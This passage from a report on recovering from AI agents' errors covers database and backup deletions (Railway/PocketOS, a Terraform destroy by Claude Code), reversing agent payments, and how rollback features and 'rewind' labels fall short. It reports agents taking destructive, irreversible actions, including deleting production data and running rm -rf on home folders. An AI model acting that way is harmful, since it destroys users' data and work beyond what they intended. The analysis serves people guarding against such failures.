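A Railway employee had explained this to another customer less than two weeks earlier. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same command, and asked whether Railway had any snapshot. The employee replied that the deletion was permanent, that the API documentation warned of this, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Yet when Crane reported his loss, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, answered, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." Cooper seems to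 have been surprised, though he may have been thinking of Railway's tests for agents, which he mentioned next.

Crane could not find his recent backups either. Railway's documentation contained the warning "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and he concluded that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. The newest backup he could use was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as customers arrived to collect cars. Companies that had signed up recently were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

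Abdelwahab gives a different account of the backups, writing that the request also triggered their deletion, which made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway separately keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure, whether or not the customer has set up any backups.

About two days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the recovery was apparently complete. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored PocketOS's backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab said whether the data came from the customer's own backups or from the disaster backups. PocketOS had lost access to its recent backups along with the volume, but Railway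 still had at least one usable copy.

Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May, and delayed the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab also promised to revisit how customers create tokens. Crane had complained that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. He described the narrower tokens as limiting which projects a program can reach. He doesn't mention a token that could change a domain but not delete a disk, which is what Crane had thought he had.

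Railway's *Backups* lists the warning that Crane quoted among the feature's known limitations. A customer who wants a copy that survives a wiped volume has to keep it somewhere else.

### What customers believed afterwards

Before the deletion, Crane overestimated his protection. He hadn't known that the token could delete a volume, and he later told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." Afterwards he thought he had lost more than he had, writing that three months of reservations were gone when Railway could still recover them. That mistake was reasonable, because he could find no recent backup and, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Journalists also reported the loss as final. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* said that the backups had been "zapped".

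News of the rescue then gave another customer false hope. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had lost bookings and financial records to a database command that deletes a whole group of tables. They asked Railway to check its disaster backups, citing Abdelwahab's post as proof that these had saved PocketOS. Someone on the forum replied that PocketOS had lost a volume, whereas docrocket-mad's volume was intact and the database on it had carried out a valid command. Railway couldn't reverse that without backups that the customer had made or scheduled. docrocket-mad accepted this, but wrote that the post had arguably given the impression that Railway "protects against more than it does".

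In early May, a customer made the opposite mistake. In *Postgres DB Recovery*, shawn-gay (2026) wrote that they had accidentally deleted a volume a few minutes earlier, and described it as permanently removed. Railway's support bot replied that they had 48 hours to restore it with a link in their email. These are only two cases, but in both, knowing that Railway had once restored a deleted database didn't help the customer predict what would happen to their own.

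### Backups that the agent can delete

People keep backups on other machines so that a disk failure doesn't destroy both the data and the backup. But an agent's mistaken command can delete a backup on any machine if the agent's credentials allow it.

An agent can delete backups without targeting them. In February 2026, as alexeyondata recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Claude Code deleted a database with two and a half years of students' coursework. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". He had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform began creating duplicates, which he asked the agent to clean up. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across, and the agent started using it without his noticing. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, which removed everything listed in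 the old file, including the live database, and the automatic snapshots disappeared with it.

He had expected those snapshots to survive. The AWS event log showed that a backup had run at 2 a.m., but nothing opened when he clicked the entry. He paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

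Security specialists already plan for someone deleting backups with valid credentials, because criminals who encrypt a company's data for ransom often try to destroy the backups first. Microsoft (2021) warns that attackers can use compromised accounts to delete backups, and its Azure Backup service keeps deleted ones for an extra 14 days. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further and suggests that a backup service refuse every request to alter or delete an existing backup, with the owner deciding in advance how long to keep it. Agents usually don't aim to destroy backups, but a service that refuses all such requests stops them too.

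This also explains why retention sometimes saves people who didn't know about it. The customers had no access to the copies that rescued PocketOS and the coursework, so their agents couldn't delete them. But customers also can't see whether such a copy exists or restore it themselves. One user, antjanlaban, asked Railway for a copy and was told no.

After his loss, alexeyondata set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and queries it to check that the backup works. He also turned on deletion protection, though he notes that someone could still switch it off from the command line. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

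### The price list

Rewind doesn't bring back the price list from step 6. As with a booking number, the developer should copy down the agent's delete command before rewinding, or look for it in the storage service's log. What happens next depends on the service:

- If the agent moved the file to the trash in Google Drive, its owner can restore it within 30 days.
- If the agent used `files.delete`, the file isn't in the trash. The company's administrator may be able to restore it for 25 days, but Google's instructions mainly describe files that a user has emptied from the trash, so the developer should ask at once and not count on it.
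- If the file was in S3 with versioning on and the agent sent a plain delete request, someone with access can remove the marker. There is no deadline unless the company has a rule that clears out old versions.
- If the agent erased the only version, or nobody had turned versioning on, the company needs a separate backup.

If all of that fails, the developer can ask colleagues, who may still have a copy of the price list in their email.

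## Reversing a payment an agent has made

The payment to the designer in step 7 differs from the email in step 5 because someone other than the recipient can sometimes reverse it. A bank or card company may return the payer's money even if the seller objects. The refund is still compensation, since both it and the payment stay on the statement, but a payer with a good claim may recover the full amount. The strength of the claim depends on how the agent paid and what went wrong.

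### Four payment methods

A US cardholder disputes a credit card charge by writing to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide for merchants, the cardholder has 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, to resolve the dispute. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on credit cards, the cardholder can object that whoever made the charge had no authority to use the card, that the cardholder did not accept the goods, or that the seller did not deliver them as agreed. For a complaint about goods, the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, does not require the cardholder to contact the seller first.

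If the issuer agrees with the cardholder, it credits the account and normally recovers the money from the merchant through a chargeback, a procedure set out in the card networks' rules. The merchant therefore bears the loss in practice, as the law firm Goodwin's guide *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) points out. A merchant with too many chargebacks also risks penalties or losing its payment processor.

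Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. If a customer reports a transfer they did not authorise, the bank has to refund it unless it can prove that they authorised it. The customer can lose up to $50 if they report within two business days of discovering the problem, and up to $500 if they report later. If they let 60 days pass after the statement, there is no limit on what they can lose from later transfers. The bank may credit the account provisionally while it investigates. Once it finds an error, it has one business day to correct it, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*. If it finds none, it has to explain this in writing and can take back the provisional credit. A customer whose complaint is about the goods has to rely mainly on the card network's chargeback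 rules.

Zelle, an American service for instant transfers between bank accounts, gives the payer much less time to act. Its payments are "generally instant and irreversible", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *PSI Majority Staff Report on Zelle* (2024). Regulation E still protects customers if a thief breaks into their account and sends the money, but generally not if a scammer tricks them into sending it themselves. Zelle does require banks to reimburse some victims of impostor scams.

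A payer who simply makes a mistake depends mostly on the recipient to return the money. Elliott, in *Sent money to the wrong person through Zelle?*, describes a man who meant to send $850 to the truck driver delivering his car. He got one digit of the number wrong, and the stranger who received the money kept it and disappeared.

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase designed a payment protocol called x402 that lets agents pay with stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold the same value as a currency such as the dollar. A website responds to the agent's request by asking for payment, the agent sends a signed payment, and the money moves at once without anyone approving it. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, neither the consumer nor the merchant has a right to reverse the payment. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but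 they usually do so only when a court or law enforcement agency asks.

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, compares these payments to cash. It has published a design for adding refunds, in which a program holds the money for a set period and an agreed arbiter can send it back. But the design protects only buyers who paid through such a program.

Users may not know which payment method their agent chose. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American banks, warns in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that agents looking for lower prices may route payments through new systems with weaker protections than the card networks.

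### When the agent buys the wrong thing

In one of the Consumer Bankers Association's examples, a user asks for five apples and the agent orders five pounds of them, about 20 apples. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, and nobody stole anything. Payment rules cover theft well and bad sellers fairly well, but they have no category for this kind of mistake. The table shows a US consumer's rights in each case.

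| What went wrong | Credit card | Debit card | Zelle | Stablecoin through x402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: a thief uses the account | Refund, minus $50 at most | Refund, minus more if the customer reports late | Refund | No right to a refund |
| Merchant error: the seller sends the wrong item | Dispute it as not delivered as agreed | Chargeback under the network's rules | Ask the seller | Ask the seller |
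| Agent error: the seller sends what the agent ordered, but the user wanted something else | Unsettled | Probably no right under Regulation E | Ask the seller | Ask the seller |

The debit card entry for agent error depends on how Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer. The eCFR text defines it as a transfer that "a person other than the consumer" starts without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", which can be a card, a code or another means of accessing the account. The exclusion lasts until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

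The official commentary, reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, applies this to family members and co-workers, so the consumer is fully liable when one of them goes beyond what the consumer allowed. If someone lends their brother a debit card to buy groceries and he also buys a television, the cardholder pays for the television.

An agent is not a person, but that probably doesn't help the consumer. If a court treated the agent as a tool, it would treat the transfer as the consumer's own, so the transfer could not be unauthorised. If the court looked at the company that runs the agent, the exclusion would probably apply because the consumer gave that company access. A consumer has a better argument if a criminal took control of the agent, because somebody the consumer never trusted started the transfer.

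Lawyers disagree about how clear this is. Goodwin calls the question between user and bank "largely settled" and says a user who gives credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear "at best" whether the exclusion covers AI agents, though its members would benefit if it did. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on this in November 2026. Goodwin's reading seems to fit the wording of the regulation better when a working agent makes an ordinary mistake. Goodwin expects the harder disputes to be between users and the companies that provide the agents, where the outcome depends on what the user asked for and what records exist.

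The exclusion ends when the consumer notifies the bank. Telling the agent to stop spending, or rewinding the conversation in which the user gave it permission, does not notify the bank.

Credit card users can also argue that they never accepted the goods. Goodwin expects buyers who merely dislike an agent's choice to try this, since they have every incentive to describe their regret as non-acceptance. A merchant might reply that the agent accepted the goods on the buyer's behalf, because Regulation Z also mentions acceptance by "the consumer's designee" (*Billing error resolution*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). Nobody seems to have tested either argument with an AI agent. Users would probably fail if they claimed instead that the agent had no authority, because the regulation counts "apparent authority" as enough.

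British law is more generous to people who fall for scams. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most customers tricked by scammers into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. Those rules do not cover an ordinary disagreement with an honest seller, so they would not help with the apples. British payment companies usually bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. Whether an agent's mistaken purchase is unauthorised depends on what the customer consented to.

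Neither the UK nor the United States had changed its law for AI agents by mid-November 2026, according to Chargeflow. The UK Treasury asked in July whether the rules on consent and liability should change, but had not yet published its response. In the United States, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said in September that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents.

### What the payment schemes offer

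The card networks have moved faster than legislators. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow, the version in Visa's October rulebook requires the agent's provider to obtain the cardholder's consent, act only on criteria the cardholder has set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. The cardholder is responsible for whatever the agent does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to Visa's rules as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*.

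Visa added no new dispute procedure for payments made by agents. A cardholder can still dispute a payment because a parcel never came, but a bad choice by the agent is not a recognised reason. TinyFish gives the example of a user who allows purchases under $500 from travel merchants, after which the agent books the wrong flight. The payment is within the limit and the airline has done nothing wrong. The user would need to prove how the agent understood the request, but the order confirmation shows only which flight it booked.

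Mastercard has concentrated on better evidence. Its Verifiable Intent framework links the consumer's identity, their instructions and the outcome of the purchase in one tamper-resistant record that everyone can consult in a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. This record would help with the flight if the instructions were specific, but it doesn't settle who pays if they were vague. FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules when it reviewed them in spring 2026.

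Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, works with signed permissions called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways of using them:

- If the user is present, they see the exact basket and sign it.
- If the user is away, they sign a set of limits in advance. The agent later signs a specific purchase, and the merchant's software checks that purchase against the limits.

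AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw, but the protocol leaves handling disputes to others.

A mandate's protection depends on the limits the user sets. If the limits are "a water filter, under $100", an $80 filter that doesn't fit the user's tap passes every check, and the user's signature then counts as evidence for the seller. If the limits include the model number, the merchant's software should reject the wrong model before payment.

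Two proposals address disputes and refunds, though both are individual drafts, not agreed internet standards. IETF's *ADRP* (2026) would add arbitration to AP2. An agent could flag a suspicious purchase, but only the user could file a binding dispute, for a fee. An arbitrator would then decide whether to release the money, refund it or split it. IETF's *x402-refund-receipt* (2026) proposes a standard way to record full, partial and rejected refunds for x402. The record would document the seller's decision but would not give the buyer a right to a refund.

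American Express made the most direct promise about agent error in April 2026, when it announced that it would protect cardholders from charges if an agent registered with the company departs from what they asked for. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* cover the full price and other reasonable costs. The agent must have sent American Express the cardholder's confirmed instructions, and the cardholder must first try to return the item where possible. American Express may also refuse a claim if the instructions were subjective, such as "best" or "really nice".

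A user might naturally ask a shopping agent for the best filter and get a poor one. If they had heard that American Express covers agent mistakes, they could then find that the protection doesn't apply. The American Express announcement referred to protection "in the future", and Fortune (2026) reported that agents were still making few purchases at the time.

### One filter, two payment methods

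Suppose a user asks an agent to order a replacement kitchen water filter. The right model costs $40, but the agent buys a different one for $80 from an honest seller. FBT Gibbons uses nearly the same example.

If the agent paid by credit card, the user might proceed like this:

1. They ask the seller to take the filter back. The law doesn't require this, but it is usually the quickest way to get a refund.
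2. If the seller refuses, they write to the card issuer within the 60 days, say that they did not accept the filter, and include the instructions they gave the agent.
3. The seller replies that it delivered exactly what the agent ordered, perhaps with a signed mandate as proof.
4. The issuer decides within 90 days. If the user wins, the seller loses the $80. Otherwise the user has paid $80 for a filter that doesn't fit.

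If the agent paid through x402, the seller had the money before the user saw the order. The user can still ask for a refund, and a seller with a good returns policy will give one. If the seller refuses, the user has no card issuer to dispute the payment with. The user could complain to the company behind the agent or take it to court, but participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association meeting doubted that many consumers would pursue such small claims. Lawsuits are expensive, and most online services make customers agree to arbitration instead of joint lawsuits.

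If the seller cooperates, the two users end up in the same position. They may not discover that the payment method mattered until a seller refuses.

### What shoppers expect

No survey seems to have asked people which payments they think they can reverse, so we don't know how many would expect to get the $80 back. One of the closest figures comes from a survey commissioned by the payments company Block, in which 53% of scam victims who told their bank recovered money, according to PYMNTS's *53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank*. That figure measures how many victims recovered money rather than how many expected to, and it leaves out those who never told their bank, some of whom may have assumed the money was gone.

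Surveys about shopping agents measure whether people would use one. Worldpay's *Agentic Commerce Liability Is Still Being Written* reports that 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase for them. Mastercard reports that only one in ten were willing to let an agent do so autonomously. The word "autonomously" may explain much of the difference, since people who would let an agent fill in the checkout form may still want to confirm the purchase themselves. Both companies process payments and have a commercial interest in the results.

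Half of the respondents to Worldpay's survey said fraud protections would make them trust agent shopping more. This is the best available evidence that people connect payment protection with letting an agent buy things for them. But fraud protection would not have helped with the filter, and the survey doesn't show whether respondents knew it doesn't help in cases like that.

People may carry their card habits over to agents. The Consumer Bankers Association credits legal limits on losses with giving Americans the confidence to move from cash and cheques to debit cards. It also predicts that someone who receives too many apples from an agent's order will probably call their bank. A person who has won card disputes before may well expect to win that dispute too. This is an inference from how people use cards, and nobody has yet measured it with agent purchases.

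The question may not come up often while people still approve each purchase. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in the United States in November 2026, asks the user to confirm every payment with a check such as Face ID, according to Chargeflow. That gives the user a chance to notice the wrong filter, but a user who confirms without looking will find it harder to claim later that they didn't authorise the payment. OpenAI also plans to let users approve purchases in advance.

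### The designer's invoice

Rewind does not return the money from step 7, but the developer may not want it back. The invoice was outstanding, so if the designer had done the work, the company owed the money whichever plan it meant to retire. The developer should check the amount and the account details against the invoice. If they match, the developer can leave the payment alone and only needs to make sure the agent doesn't pay again when it repeats the task.

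If the agent paid too much, the simplest remedy is to ask the designer to return the difference or take it off the next invoice. The company should not count on consumer protections. In the United States, state law governs payment orders from businesses. Goodwin explains that such an order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it, as long as the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith. If the money went to the wrong account, the developer should call the bank immediately. The bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but it may already be gone.

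## What happened when people used recovery features

Recovery features often do less than their product documents describe. Hapuarachchi searched for public accounts of people using these features on real work and recorded the outcome of each attempt. Of 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial recovery and 45 a failure, and 10 were unclear.

The search covered 50 systems and ended on 9 November 2026. Twenty-six were coding-agent harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, 12 were open-source programs that keep agents running over long periods, such as OpenHands and n8n, and 12 were research systems. Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone relying on the research systems' recovery guarantees outside a test, so all 128 reports concern the other 38 systems.

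A report counted only if an identifiable person described using a mechanism in a particular run or incident.

| Mechanism | What it does | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and resume | Continues an interrupted run from a saved point | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | Returns the agent's own state to an earlier point | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | Lets a person allow, refuse or stop an action | 22 | 7 |
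| Trace log | Keeps a record of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, validation checks and sandboxes | Repeat a failed step, test the work, or confine the agent | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation | Offsets changes the agent made in outside systems | 0 | 0 |

Resuming from a checkpoint led to 13 partial recoveries and 13 failures. Typically, a session resumed only after the user deleted leftover lock files by hand, or it resumed without its settings.

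Human approval led to recovery in seven cases and failed in nine. Some people interrupted an agent that was stuck in a loop. But one Gemini CLI user clicked "allow always" to get a stalled package installation moving, and the agent then ran `rm -rf` on their home folders.

Trace logs were the only mechanism that never failed outright. A log shows people what happened so they can make repairs themselves, but it doesn't restore anything. The good record may also be partly due to how people report incidents, since someone who finds nothing useful in a log is unlikely to report having used it to recover.

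None of the 38 products offers compensation for an agent's external effects. Langflow and Letta come closest, but they only clean up their own records when a later step fails. Compensation has been tested on benchmarks in three of the research systems.

### Why these are not failure rates

These reports favor failures, so one full recovery in 15 doesn't mean that rollback works 7% of the time. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is GitHub issues, which people usually open when something has broken. The rules also exclude statements of habit, such as a developer writing that they rewind every day without trouble.

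Each product also contributes at most one outcome per mechanism, so the 15 rollback reports come from 15 different products. An undo command that has worked a million times counts the same as one that a few people have tried. The figures therefore can't be used as rates, but they do show that the problems aren't confined to one or two badly made products.

Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each graded all 50 systems without seeing the other's results, using rules that Hapuarachchi had fixed before the search began. For each system and mechanism, they graded the strength of the evidence, from nothing found up to use in a real run. They agreed on 298 of 400 grades. An AI agent then settled the disagreements without knowing which model had given which grade. Hapuarachchi checked every final label against the evidence, but no second person did so independently.

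The models agreed less often on how an attempt had turned out. In 35 cases, they agreed that someone had used a mechanism but disagreed about the outcome. That number is large compared with 128 reports, so the split between partial recoveries and failures is probably less reliable than the finding that full recoveries were rare in these reports.

### Restores that destroy other work

In some failed recoveries, users lost work unrelated to the agent's mistake. The Aider user, for example, lost their own uncommitted edits when they ran undo. According to its release notes, Aider fixed what looks like the same bug in version 0.27.0, in early 2024. Undo has since touched only the files in the last commit. According to Aider's *Git integration*, the agent now also commits the user's own edits separately before it changes a file. The 128 reports may therefore include faults that no longer exist.

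Kilo Code's revert left sub-agents' edits in place. If the main agent had added a function and a sub-agent had written code that used it, the revert would remove the function and leave the code that needs it. Cursor had the same problem. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, its support staff suggested using `git reset` to undo the remaining edits, which can also discard users' own uncommitted work.

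A revert in Kilo Code can also remove the agent's good work. Kilo takes a snapshot at every step, but users can return only to the point just before one of their own messages. If the agent takes five good steps and one bad one in a single response, reverting the bad step removes all six.

Reverts become riskier when several agents share a folder. Cursor lets users run several chats at once on the same project, and each chat keeps its own snapshots of the files it changes. If one chat saves a file at 10:00 and another adds a function to it at 10:10, reverting the first chat restores the 10:00 version and removes the function. Cursor's staff called this a known limitation in *Cursor needs a clearer revert workflow, especially when using Multitask* and gave no date for a fix. They advised people to commit before starting parallel tasks and to give each agent its own working copy. The user who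 complained wanted Cursor to show conflicts before overwriting anything.

According to Kiro, if someone runs a code-formatting tool on a file after the agent's snapshot, reverting to that checkpoint also removes the formatting changes.

Those losses follow from how the products store their snapshots, but Cursor's undo deleted whole files because of a bug. Early in 2026 the bug also affected people who rejected a suggested edit. In *Rejecting suggested changes can delete the entire file*, one user reproduced it by asking the agent to create a file, accepting the file, asking for a change, and rejecting the change.

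Undo also deleted files that existed before the agent started work. *Clicking undo after agent finishes work deletes the file* describes two such losses in one day. Cursor's staff later said that version 2.5 fixed the bug, but the user who reported it was already running 2.5.14, and another user still had the problem in 2.5.17. The staff told people to look for their files in a checkpoint, in Git or in the editor's timeline.

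Google's Antigravity had a similar fault. According to *Bug Report*, clicking "Restore" on an earlier message opened a confirmation box that marked files from later turns "Delete", and confirming removed them. Restore should delete files that the agent created after that message, but it should return older files to their earlier contents. The report doesn't clearly distinguish the two cases. A second user also lost files twice in one day after pressing revert, but still had everything in Git. Google later replied that the problem should be resolved.

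### Three ways to restore a file

A restore doesn't have to overwrite later work. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file:

- A whole-file restore puts back the saved copy, whatever has happened since.
- A guarded restore puts back the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
- A three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it and now. It takes out the agent's change and keeps later ones, but stops if the two overlap.

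They tried each method in four situations on four small files with different characters and line endings, for 48 observations in all.

| Situation | Whole-file restore | Guarded restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file afterwards | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Somebody edits a different paragraph | Erases the later edit | Changes nothing | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
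| Somebody edits the same line | Erases the later edit | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |
| No copy of the original is available | The agent's edit doesn't go ahead | The agent's edit doesn't go ahead | The agent's edit doesn't go ahead |

The results were identical across the four files, so the 48 observations amount to 12 distinct results. As with the deleted database table, a simple before-and-after comparison would count the whole-file restore as a success every time. When the other two methods "change nothing", the later work is safe but the agent's mistake remains, and a person has to resolve it.

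If the developer had fixed a typo in the source file before rewinding, Kiro's whole-file restore would lose the fix, and Copilot CLI's guarded restore would leave the agent's edit in place. A three-way merge would bring back the plan and keep the fix, unless the two changes overlapped.

The merge is the best of the three for text, but it compares only the words in the file. If a colleague's new code relies on something the agent wrote elsewhere in the file, a merge can remove the agent's part without finding a conflict and break the colleague's code. Waghmare and Sufi also didn't test what happens if somebody edits the file while the restore is running.

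An agent that controls a browser can destroy a user's work by closing a tab that contains a half-written message. Waghmare and Sufi closed test pages and reopened them with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox brought back unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. Waghmare and Sufi tested Safari by a different method, so the browser itself may not be the reason. None of the three browsers brought back an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor.

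### The survey behind the 79% figure

Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 Kore.ai survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. Kore.ai, which sells software for building and controlling agents, paid the research firm Propeller Insights to question 408 IT and engineering leaders at American companies that already run agents.

Kore.ai has published the 79% figure with two different meanings, and Wu and colleagues probably use the right one. Kore.ai's press release, *72% of Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Operate With Unmanaged Risk* (2026), supports their reading, giving 79% as the share who "have had to reverse an action taken by an AI agent". Kore.ai's *Agent Productivity Index 2026* (2026) instead gives it as the share of consequential autonomous actions that required manual reversal, but a note at the end explains that the index's percentages are shares of respondents. The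 index's wording would also mean that agents get about four in five of their important actions wrong, and few companies would keep using agents that did.

It is unclear which respondents the 79% refers to. In the same survey, 82% said their agents had taken consequential actions on their own. If Propeller Insights asked only that group about reversals, about 65% of the full sample had reversed something.

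In Kore.ai's *Are your AI agents production-ready?* (2026), "reversed" seems to have meant repair work by staff. The report describes teams that work out what happened, trace the affected systems, undo the action, check for further damage and tell the people concerned. Respondents rated 93% of the reversals as moderately or very costly, and only 9% said full recovery from an agent failure took less than 30 minutes. The survey is reasonable evidence that many companies have had to repair the effects of an agent's actions, but it doesn't measure how often a rollback feature reversed them.

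Even that conclusion depends on a sample that Kore.ai describes inconsistently. The press release says the companies had 2,000 or more employees, while the index gives a range of 1,001 to 5,000. The press release also reports a margin of error of three percentage points, but the margin for a random sample of 408 people is nearly five.

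## How words such as rewind and time travel shape expectations

Many of the users in these reports expected a rollback to restore more than it did, perhaps partly because makers describe the features with sweeping terms such as "rewind" and "time travel". Makers usually state the limits in their documentation, but a person about to click "Restore" may never have opened it.

### What makers promise and where they state the limits

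The wording in the table below comes from the makers' own pages. The table includes two products not mentioned earlier in this report, IBM's coding agent Bob and Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code. *Review and revert agent changes* describes Visual Studio Code's recovery options. Kiro's wording comes from Vogel and Kiuna's *Never lose your way*, the November 2025 post that introduced its checkpoints.

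| Product | Wording | A limit its maker also states | Where the maker states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | "Restore Checkpoint" | Doesn't reverse terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to outside services | Just below the instructions |
| IBM Bob | "always undo unwanted changes" | Makes no automatic checkpoint before a command | Two sentences later |
| LangGraph | "time travel" | Repeats model calls and API requests | Same page |
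| Claude Code | "rewind to previous states" | Doesn't restore changes by shell commands or most subagent edits | Further down the page |
| Replit | "complete snapshot" | Doesn't restore the production database | Further down the page |
| Kiro | "rolls back everything" | Doesn't track file changes by shell commands | A separate page |

Visual Studio Code is the most direct, listing outside services' recovery controls as a separate option for deployments, database changes and similar changes.

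Kiro has the largest gap between what is promised and what the feature can reverse. In their post, Vogel and Kiuna define "everything" as the conversation and all file changes the agent made, so a careful reader wouldn't expect the button to unsend an email. But even this definition is too broad, because the button doesn't restore files that the agent changed with shell commands. Kiro's documentation stated that limit at least a day before the post appeared. The post does warn that a restore covers only files that Kiro modified during the session, but a reader could easily take that to include files it modified with a command.

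This limit applies to one of Vogel and Kiuna's examples. They encourage developers to experiment with a new library (ready-made code for programs to use) because the checkpoint is there if they need it. An agent usually installs a library with a shell command, which downloads it and adds it to the project's list of required software. Restoring the checkpoint would remove the code the agent wrote to use the library, but leave the library installed and on the list.

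In another post from the same day, Kiro said it creates a checkpoint every time the agent "makes a change or takes an action". It creates only one per prompt, so a developer who had read only the announcement would expect far more checkpoints than there are.

Replit tells users that "you never have to worry about losing your work". This is largely true for work inside the project, because someone who rolls back too far can usually roll forward again. But an agent can do a lot of harm without losing any of the developer's work, for example by emailing the wrong customers. The last step in Replit's instructions is to check that the files, database and conversation match the checkpoint, although a rollback doesn't change the database by default.

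"Time travel" in LangGraph can repeat an action instead of undoing it. *Time Travel*, an older LangChain help page, used the name for two debugging techniques, replaying a run and forking it, which means changing something before continuing. Both rerun the later steps, so a step that sent an email would send another. LangChain warns that the command for forking "does **not** roll back a thread". LangGraph's users are programmers and may well know this. However, Vogel and Kiuna also compare Kiro's restore to time travel, where the phrase does mean undoing changes.

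The most common warning from makers, including Anthropic, Cursor and Kiro, is that checkpoints don't replace version control such as Git. That is good advice for files, but version control can't undo a mistaken email or payment.

### How a label could mislead

It is unclear from the word "rewind" alone what goes back. Rewinding a film moves all of it, and the words "session" and "time" also suggest that everything goes back, but a checkpoint covers only part of what happened.

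Replit and Kiro compare checkpoints to save points in a video game. The comparison works well for files. However, in a single-player game, the program holds the entire game world, so loading a save restores all of it. An agent works in a world that other people and companies also change, and nobody has a saved copy of that world.

The label also stays the same whatever the agent has done. The developer who retired the wrong subscription plan would have seen the same "rewind" button if the agent had only edited one file. The button would not have shown that this run also included an email and a payment.

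A command's name is clearer when it includes what the command rewinds. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a guide for programmers who build agents on Claude Code, describes a command called `rewindFiles`. As its name suggests, it restores files but not the conversation. The name `/rewind` in Kiro's command-line version doesn't show that the command leaves files unchanged. Even "rewind files" is too broad, because Anthropic's command doesn't reverse changes made through the shell, but a fully accurate name would probably be too long for a button.

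Users can also read a label too narrowly. A Cursor user reports that undoing one agent's changes also undid those of a second open agent (*In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*). The user had expected the command to affect only the agent whose chat they were in.

Researchers have also used "rollback" loosely. *PrecogUI* (2026), a paper about agents that operate apps through the screen, separates three operations that had shared the name: pressing buttons such as Back or Home, restarting a test task from the beginning, and restoring a saved state on a simulated device. Only the third is a rollback to a checkpoint. None of them can take back a purchase or a message, and the paper excludes such actions from its autonomous tests.

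This explains how wording could mislead people, but doesn't show whether it does. No published experiment seems to have shown people the same agent run with different button labels and asked what each button would reverse. The nearest evidence comes from web browsers and cars.

### What people believe about private browsing

Private browsing, like a rollback, has limits that aren't clear from its name. The browser discards the user's history and cookies when the session ends, but websites, employers and internet providers can still record what the user did.

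*Your Secrets Are Safe* (Wu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) tested whether browsers' explanations of private browsing give people the right idea of what it does. The researchers recruited 460 people in the United States online, asked them to imagine a new browser called Onyx, and gave each person one of 13 explanations to read. Twelve came from real browsers, and the other was deliberately uninformative, promising to protect the user's privacy without explaining how.

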